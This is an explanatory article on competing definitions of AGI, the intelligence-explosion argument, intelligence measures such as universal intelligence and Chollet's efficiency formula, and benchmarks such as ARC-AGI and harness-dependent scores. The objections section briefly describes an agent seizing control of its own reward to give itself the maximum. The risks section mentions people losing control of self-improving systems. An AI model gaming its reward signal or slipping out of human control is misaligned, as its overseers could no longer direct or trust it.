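# Artificial general intelligence and the intelligence explosion: competing accounts and arguments

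## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a person, or better. Researchers disagree over what would count as AGI. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. An intelligence explosion is one way superintelligence might arrive quickly. AI systems would do the research that produces better AI systems, which would do that research faster, so that years of progress would take months. The British mathematician I. J. Good published an early version of the argument in 1965.

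For decades the intelligence explosion was speculation about machines that nobody knew how to build. AI companies now use their own systems for much of the work of building the next ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, which was not the case a year earlier. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers. They consider the evidence for a coming explosion preliminary and sometimes mixed, but strong enough to warrant urgent preparation.

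The debate covers three related disputes. The first is about what general intelligence is and how anyone would recognise it in a machine. The second is about whether the feedback loop of AI improving AI would keep speeding up progress, or would fade as ideas became harder to find and chips ran short. The third is about the outcome, which might be a single general agent (an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions) or a large and growing collection of separate AI services.

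A machine need not be generally intelligent to set off the loop. It needs to be good at AI research, which is one occupation among many. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate "narrow" capability, or skill at finding better algorithms, from the "broad" capability that matters to the wider economy. Their condition for algorithms to improve at an ever faster rate includes only narrow capability, so this could happen while the same systems remained mediocre at most other work. They acknowledge that the separation is a strong simplification, since an AI that excelled at tasks with easily checked results would probably also excel at much of mathematics and programming, and the gains might extend further. Chan and colleagues give reasons to expect AI research to be among the first occupations that AI takes over: the work is mostly digital,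 it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies have both a commercial motive and unmatched data on how their own staff do it.

The loop in which AI speeds up AI development could involve one system or many. The engineer Eric Drexler accepts that AI will speed up the development of AI, but argues that a wide range of bounded services could do this work without a single agent at the centre.

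Chan and colleagues see three risks in a fast loop. AI capabilities could grow faster than society can steer them and adapt, and people could lose control of systems they no longer help build. One state, company or branch of government could also gain such an advantage that the others no longer checked its power. The same acceleration could bring medical cures and other benefits forward by years or decades.

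### How developers build and use current models

The systems at issue are mostly large language models. A large language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a piece of text. In pre-training, the first stage of building one, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, much of it from the internet. The text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the true continuation more likely. The size of the prediction error is called the "loss". To predict text well, a model has to acquire grammar, many facts and some ability to follow an argument, but it will continue a bad answer as readily as a good one.

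Further training makes the model useful. Developers show it demonstrations of good work by human experts, then apply reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics the score can come from checking the answer, and in programming from running the code. Chan and colleagues credit this method with much of the recent progress in both fields. It is also increasingly important as a substitute for human material, because the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to sustain the current rate of progress past 2028, and people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for a system that is better than they are. It is unclear how widely the method works. An AI can quickly test a change to a training program, but testing a new idea in biology may require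 a slow and expensive experiment.

People first used these models as chatbots. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that in 2023 the company's engineers asked a chatbot for short snippets of code and copied the output into a text editor. By 2025 they had coding agents that wrote and edited whole files, and today's agents run the code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. An agent is a model inside a loop. Surrounding software carries out the commands the model writes, such as running a program or opening a file, and feeds the results back to it as new text until the agent finishes the task or stops without finishing it.

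In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little instruction. Claude went through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it had isolated the obscure debugging option responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days. Because Anthropic chose to publish this success, it illustrates what an agent can do but is little evidence of how often agents succeed at such work.

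In current practice, "AI improving AI" means that existing models write code, run experiments and tune training procedures for the next model, or for further training of the same one. The phrase can suggest a program rewriting itself as it runs, but a model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while it works, so an agent is no more capable after finishing a hard job.

### Computing power and algorithmic efficiency

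All of this uses computing power, or "compute", which serves three purposes. Training compute is used to produce a model's weights, and the longest training runs can take three months or more. Inference compute is used to run a finished model, whether for customers or for the developer's own staff. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas, often by training smaller models that are never released. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only a tenth of its research and development compute on final training runs, and the rest on training that did not feed directly into a public product.

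Inference compute is especially important to the argument because it determines how many AI researchers a company could run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers now on staff at the leading companies. The estimate assumes that AI systems with expert-level research ability would need no more compute to run than today's models, and that the company would use all its capacity for research, leaving none for customers.

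Companies have started to move in this direction. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues quote this figure but assume that spending on such inference is still small compared with spending on human researchers and experiments. They note that almost no data exist.

Developers can also get more out of the same chips. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so if a better method halves the compute required, efficiency has doubled. As a simple illustration, Cunningham and colleagues take the prediction loss of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match it by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly two and a half times a year.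 The other estimates they collect vary a good deal:

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, small models | 1.5 times |
| Pre-training, largest models | 2.5 times |
| Pre-training, overall | 3 times |
| The whole development process, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times |
| The whole development process, 2026 estimate | 10 times |

Part of the spread comes from poor data, since outsiders have had to guess the training compute of most models released after 2024. The gap between small and large models is a separate problem, because if methods improve fastest at the largest scale, some of the apparent progress in methods may have depended on the growing supply of chips. A feedback loop running on a fixed supply might then not produce the same gains.

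Better training efficiency reduces the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, while better inference efficiency reduces the computing power needed to run it. Gains in inference let a company run more copies of the same AI researcher, and gains in training let it train a more capable one. Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of the returns to AI research effort are based on training efficiency, although inference efficiency corresponds more directly to the size of an AI workforce. Nobody has settled how to weigh the two against each other.

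### Recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosion

The term for this loop, "recursive self-improvement", has no agreed meaning. Cunningham and colleagues trace its popularity, and perhaps its origin, to writings from 2001 and 2008 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was extending Good's argument. The loosest definition covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include most technologies in human history. Better computer chips, for instance, run better chip-design software. Anthropic's June essay uses a much stricter definition, an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet".

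Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends on which definition is used. A month before that essay, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that it saw signs of AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research, and told readers that this process was recursive self-improvement, which by that definition had already begun. Scientific American, covering the June essay, set the threshold in between, at systems that build their successors "with little human input". In the inclusive sense, AI helps make better AI, which then helps more, whether or not people still take part. This sense is more useful for following the argument, because much of the effect could arrive while people are still involved. Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if people still chose the research directions, because each of them would be steering far more work than before.

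To avoid this confusion, Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs, such as human staff or training compute. AI has advanced quickly for years while companies multiplied their spending on chips and people, so that progress is no evidence that AI could keep up the pace by itself. Even full automation of research would not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, since each new improvement might be harder to find than the last.

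"Intelligence explosion" causes more trouble, because two groups defined it differently in September 2026. Chan and colleagues define it as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They focus on a software-only version, in which progress comes from better algorithms and data while the stock of chips stays roughly constant, since new chips depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Cunningham and colleagues say an intelligence explosion occurs when AI capabilities "go to infinity in finite time".

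Simple arithmetic can illustrate growth of that second kind. Suppose that capability doubles in four months, and that every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before it. The doublings then take 4 months, 3 months, 2.25 months and so on, and the total stays below 16 months no matter how many doublings are added. Mathematicians call the end point a finite-time singularity. No real process could reach it, as Chan and colleagues note about equations of this type, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and physical hardware can only run so fast.

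The same events can therefore count as an intelligence explosion under one definition and not the other. If AI progress ran at ten times its present speed for a year and then levelled off, it would meet Chan and colleagues' definition but not Cunningham and colleagues'. An economist who doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen may be denying only that progress will become infinite, and may still expect a decade of progress in a year. Both definitions involve self-sustaining acceleration. Chan and colleagues regard it as necessary for a software-driven explosion in their sense, but not sufficient, because progress could also speed up slowly and stop early. They also concede that nobody has worked out precisely how to tell when an explosion has started.

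### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about war. It considered what would happen if rival powers acquired fully automated military production or self-replicating molecular factories, a technology Drexler had proposed. By advanced artificial general intelligence, Gubrud meant systems that matched or surpassed the human brain in complexity and speed, could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". His examples included running a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. He did not think such systems needed to be conscious. The paper also connected AGI with the feedback loop, describing human-level systems that work as engineers on their own improvement and produce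 an "explosion of intelligence".

Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, had written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, and AI researchers did not pick the phrase up from him. It entered their field separately. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on approaches to AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years afterwards. He had rejected "strong AI" because it implied that everyone else's systems were weak, which seemed unfair to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Philosophers also already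 used the phrase for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

Deep Blue also helps to explain why the new term caught on. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that some researchers of the late 1990s and early 2000s thought the field had become absorbed in single tasks such as games and had lost sight of its original goal of broadly capable machines. They used "AGI" to return to that goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that divided the field into people doing meaningful work and everyone else, although the supposedly limited projects later helped to advance machine intelligence. Mitchell adds that the meaning has since narrowed. As robots kept struggling to handle objects, common definitions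 dropped the physical world, which would exclude Gubrud's mines and airplanes. They came to cover cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

Goertzel never thought "artificial general intelligence" was a good description. He had doubts about "general" because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others, so generality can only be a matter of degree. He found "intelligence" even more troublesome, and Legg later helped compile more than seventy definitions of it.

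## General intelligence as the ability to learn new tasks

Some researchers hold that intelligence is the ability to learn, and that skills are only its product. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, but if someone changed the rules, Kasparov would still be a strong player and Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. Legg and Hutter (2007) use this example in *Universal Intelligence* to introduce a mathematical definition of intelligence that applies to any machine. Legg also suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel.

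### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter reduced the many definitions they had collected to one sentence: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this exact, they describe an agent and an environment that take turns, with the agent sending an action and the environment returning an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, sees the result, and wins the coins if the guess was right. The best guess is always one head if the coins are fair, but an intelligent player would eventually notice if they were biased and change the guess. Like the treats people use to train a dog, the reward lets the agent learn the goal without understanding language.

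The formula adds up how well the agent does everywhere:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. The sign Σ means that the formula adds up the results over all computable environments, which are those a computer program could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. The total may never exceed 1.
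- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long random string has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π), the result, is the agent's universal intelligence.

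The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents that choose well between such explanations.

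A toy case with three environments, of complexity 2, 4 and 6, shows how strongly the simple ones dominate. In this table, the specialist masters the most complex environment and fails in the other two, while the learner does moderately well in the simple ones.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.2 |
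| C | 6 | 1/64 | 1 | 0 |
| Universal intelligence | | | 0.016 | 0.14 |

The learner scores almost nine times as high. Environment A accounts for about three quarters of the points available, so an agent that was perfect in B and C but earned nothing in A would score less (0.078) than one that earned half the reward in A and nothing elsewhere (0.125). The full measure covers infinitely many environments, and any realistic task takes far more than six bits to describe. Chess therefore counts for very little, and Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would rank below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned reward.

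An agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, because it maximises the same weighted average that the formula computes. Hutter had defined AIXI some years earlier, and the measure grew out of his work on it. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, and gives each a probability according to the weight 2^(−K). Each observation raises the probability of the environments that predicted it and lowers that of the others. Before every move, AIXI considers all possible sequences of future actions and results in the remaining environments, then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

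This doesn't make AIXI the best agent for any particular world. Hibbard points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it starts with no knowledge about Earth, while a purpose-built driving system starts with a good deal.

### Objections to the measure

Nobody can calculate the score, because no general procedure exists for finding the shortest program that describes something. Legg and Hutter accept this but distinguish a definition from a test. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one with no regularity, although no one can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed list of checks, somebody could build a patterned sequence that passed them all. As a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest running an agent through a large sample of randomly generated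 environments and weighting the results. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on building such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it. For many purposes this is harmless, because one universal computer can imitate another with a fixed translation program, so switching machines changes every complexity by no more than a constant. Legg and Hutter expected a switch between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a reference machine that gives high probability to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows one particular policy, and gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. AIXI never departs, so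 its observations never reveal whether the threat is real. By choosing such a machine, one can make AIXI copy almost any computable policy. On a score calculated with a different machine, AIXI can then come arbitrarily close to the minimum, while any computable policy can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective" for this reason.

Their machines are contrived, and a defender could reply that the measure only needs a natural one. But no one has found a principled way to say which machines are natural. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), considers requiring that only a short program be needed to translate to or from a standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a partial remedy for AIXI's own behaviour,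 in which the agent deliberately explores and so can discover that a threat is empty. This improves the agent but does not change how it is scored, because the weights still depend on the choice of machine. Other critics reject the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

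A further objection is that the formula reduces success to reward. An agent does well if it collects a lot of reward, regardless of where the reward comes from or whether it reflects anything worth achieving. Legg and Hutter concede that the universe does not give out rewards. In people, the signal comes from inside, as pain does when someone touches a hot object. If an agent controlled its own reward, it could give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They think a more accurate model would have a separate goal system between agent and environment, but for simplicity they treat it as part of the environment. The measure therefore covers how well an agent pursues goals that something else has set, but not the choice of goals.

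### Intelligence as efficient learning

Legg and Hutter also define intelligence without regard to how a machine gets its results. They would call an impossibly large table of prepared answers intelligent if it could do well across a wide range of environments. They leave efficiency out of the definition too, arguing that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a person merely because its brain was smaller. However, they note that their measure favours agents that learn quickly from data.

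In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence because developers can give a system any level of skill at a task, through enough built-in knowledge or training data, without making it able to handle anything else. People find this hard to see because a person who plays chess well must have learned to, and could use the same ability to learn other things. A chess program's skill instead reflects the intelligence of its programmers. By this standard, the giant table of answers has skill but no intelligence.

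Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. For a single task, the central part of his formula is roughly:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Skill is how well the system performs after training. Priors are the share of the solution already in the system at the start. Experience is the relevant information the system received while learning that was new to it at each step. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that neither the training examples nor the starting knowledge supplies. If the simplest program that handles the training cases also handles the new ones, the difficulty is zero, and success at the task adds nothing to the system's intelligence score.

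Suppose two systems reach full skill (1) on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors worth 0.2. The first needs experience worth 0.2, so it scores 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. The second learns more slowly and needs experience worth 0.6, so it scores 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. They end up equally skilled, but the first is twice as intelligent by this measure. The full formula averages such results over all the tasks in the chosen range, giving more weight to tasks that people consider valuable.

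This account gives Occam's razor a smaller role. In one of Chollet's examples, a program learns to label points on a line as true or false. Given that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true, the shortest rule that fits is "positive numbers are true". That rule fails if the next point, −0.1, is true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearest one would label it correctly. Preparing for an uncertain future can mean keeping information that looked useless in the past.

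Chollet also rejects the idea of a universal scale of intelligence. People navigate two-dimensional layouts well, three-dimensional ones less well, and four-dimensional ones hardly at all, so even human intelligence is specialised. He argues that intelligence always applies to some range of tasks, and that people can meaningfully test only their own range. He therefore considers it a conceptual mistake to aim for general intelligence in an absolute sense, but thinks it makes sense to aim for a system with the same range and efficiency as a person.

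This choice keeps very simple environments from dominating the measure, as they do in universal intelligence, but it requires a human judgement about which tasks matter. The formula still can't be computed exactly, because it rests on the same kind of program-length complexity as universal intelligence. Chollet offers it as a guide for building tests and doesn't claim that it is the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, treats efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but expresses doubt that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it.

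### The ARC-AGI tests

Along with the definition, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the input into the output, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker then sees a new input and must draw its output, with the correct grid size and every cell right. The grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colours.

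The test is meant to hold priors and experience roughly equal for all test takers, since no tester can measure exactly what a system knows in advance. The puzzles use no language or learned symbols. They assume only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, the basic expectations that people seem to have from birth about objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and simple geometry. Every puzzle is different, and a private set stays hidden from developers.

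The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the test's private puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, performance stayed below 20% until 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and their competitions. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that ordinary language models did badly even as they grew larger, and still do. It credits the progress to two other methods. In the 2024 competition, entrants reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the examples in the puzzle at hand. OpenAI's o1 and o3 then made progress by working through a problem at length before answering.

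ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but required solvers to reason in several steps and combine several rules. People needed about 300 seconds for a typical puzzle, compared with 30 for version 1. The winning team in that year's competition, from the chip company NVIDIA, scored 24% under limits on computing power that don't apply to the leading commercial models.

The foundation no longer takes high scores on the first two versions at face value. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful attempts, millions of times. The foundation believes this has happened with both versions, by accident or on purpose. Part of its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3. The model received the puzzles as plain numbers, and the prompt never mentioned ARC or its colours, yet in its reasoning the model correctly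 called 3 green and 6 magenta. In Chollet's terms, the model had gained experience that the test did not control for. The patterned sequence that passes every check for randomness raises the same problem, since people can always design something to pass a fixed kind of test.

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, is a set of small video games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year, describes it as the first major change of format since 2019. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win, so the player has to explore, work out the goal, and plan. The private games differ from the 25 public ones to make practice on the public games less useful.

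The score measures efficiency, which brings the test closer to Chollet's definition. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. If people needed 10 actions and the AI took 20, it scores 25% for that level. In practice, a run stops once the AI has used five times the human number, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%. Later levels count for more. The best result at launch was 0.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so the model must have left most of the levels unfinished.

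The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The baseline for each level also leaves out anyone who failed to complete that level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A model could therefore outplay the average member of the public while scoring well below 100%.

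### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

Scores rose quickly after the launch. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had reached 7.8% by July 2026. In September its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference lies in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six settings for how much reasoning the model does before it acts:

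| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses treat the model's memory differently. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write down as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the record when it grows too long. OpenAI had already traced GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results to the lack of these features. The official harness at the time discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time, and it dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000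 characters. With reasoning kept and the history condensed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

In the Standard harness, Astra is like a person who forgets every thought between moves and has only a notebook to go by. That is why extra reasoning helps so much there and hardly at all in OpenAI's adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. It also criticises a widely repeated comparison, which TNW itself had published, between Astra's 99.9% in the adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain for one generation of models.

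Either figure could reasonably be considered the fair one. The foundation had originally refused to use any special harness for official scores, because a harness can include human problem-solving. Its early tests supported this concern. A harness that researchers at Duke University had built around some of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. However, keeping a model's reasoning between moves is a general feature that OpenAI also uses in ChatGPT, and it gives the model no information about the games. The human testers also kept their memories between moves. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, and it now publishes both scores. The Standard figure is better for comparing companies, while the adapter figure is closer to what people get when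 they use the product.

The foundation accepts that, by its own measure of efficiency, Astra has caught up with people. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" in a statement that OpenAI published at the launch. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games, but it found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

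Action counts don't measure computing power. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. Action counts also don't measure what a model learned in training, which is the hardest part of Chollet's formula to measure from outside. The unfamiliar private games are meant to make that training matter less, but no one can say by how much.

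ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI while others were claiming that AGI had arrived. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and it had warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove this. The benchmark's games have a fixed format, consistent rules, and a definite way to win, while much of what people learn to do has none of these features. Success on the games is therefore evidence of efficient learning in one family of tasks, but the ability to learn any skill remains untested. ARC Prize is now considering how to test for open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement.

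## General intelligence as matching what people can do

ARC Prize's definition of AGI compares how efficiently machines and people learn. Most other definitions compare what they can do, regardless of how they gained the ability. These definitions can be applied without knowing what a system learned in training, but they remain vague until they specify which people and tasks to use and how well the machine must perform. Researchers have made these choices so differently that in 2026 some considered AGI already built while others expected it around 2050.

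### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To meet this definition, a system would have to beat specialists across the workforce, such as accountants at accounting and radiologists at reading scans, although no person does more than a few of these jobs well. It would also have to be highly autonomous, so a system that did excellent work but needed a person to direct each step would not qualify.

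The charter doesn't say whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or money, or whether physical work counts. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, since the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. They like the charter's focus on what a system achieves rather than how it works, and they think economic value could serve as a measure. But artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear market price. The definition also seems to require that people use the system, so if the law kept a capable AI out of hospitals, its medical skill might never count. Morris and colleagues would judge a system by what it could do, whether or not anyone deploys it.

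### Levels of AGI

Eight Google DeepMind researchers wrote the paper, among them Shane Legg, who had suggested the term to Goertzel. The paper replaces the single threshold with a scale, modelled on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. The scale separates performance, meaning how well a system does a task, from generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it can do that well.

| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system |
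|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

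A 2025 revision renamed Level 4 "Exceptional". The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of fluent, literate writers. A general system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level, including tasks such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but handled most other tasks at the Emerging level, so they classed it as "Emerging AGI". They consider most earlier definitions of AGI to correspond to Competent AGI, and OpenAI's to be closer to Virtuoso AGI.

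Even a machine that only just reached the Competent level would have a broader range of skills than any person. Someone who writes as well as the median professional writer probably does not also program, translate and do statistics as well as the median specialist in each.

Autonomy has its own scale, which runs from a person working without AI to a fully autonomous agent. In between, the AI can be a tool for small chores, a consultant that contributes when asked, a collaborator on equal terms, or an expert that leads the work under human guidance. Greater capability makes the higher levels of autonomy possible, but people decide whether to use them. A hospital could use a very capable system only as a consultant, and the system would be no less general under this framework. It is unclear whether a system that always worked this way would be AGI under OpenAI's charter.

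The framework lacks a test. Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks that make up generality or give an exact share that a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high but below 100 percent. They suggest a benchmark that testers keep adding tasks to. It is easier to show that a system fails than that it passes, because a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the levels with a list of the human cognitive abilities an AGI should match, and argues that existing benchmarks still miss much of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people.

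### Scoring models on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) draws on psychology to provide a test for AGI. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. The comparison is with one capable person, not the combined expertise of all educated people, and it leaves out physical skills.

The tests follow Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most designers of modern intelligence tests use. The theory comes from about a century of statistical work on which test results tend to rise and fall together. It divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

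| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Finding facts in a document, spotting typos | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, planning, working out an unstated rule | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Rearranging a list, following a long video | 2% | 4% |
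| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story or an address from yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognising images, mentally rotating shapes | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, comparing and reacting quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

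Current models score zero on memory storage because their weights are fixed. Developers work around this by giving the model a long text record of its earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this inefficient and say it fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. They make a similar point about letting a model search for facts it cannot reliably recall, because a search engine does not help the model remember its own past.

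The list describes tasks and gives examples but has no fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a model with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train its model on the answers. It also means two graders may give the same model different scores.

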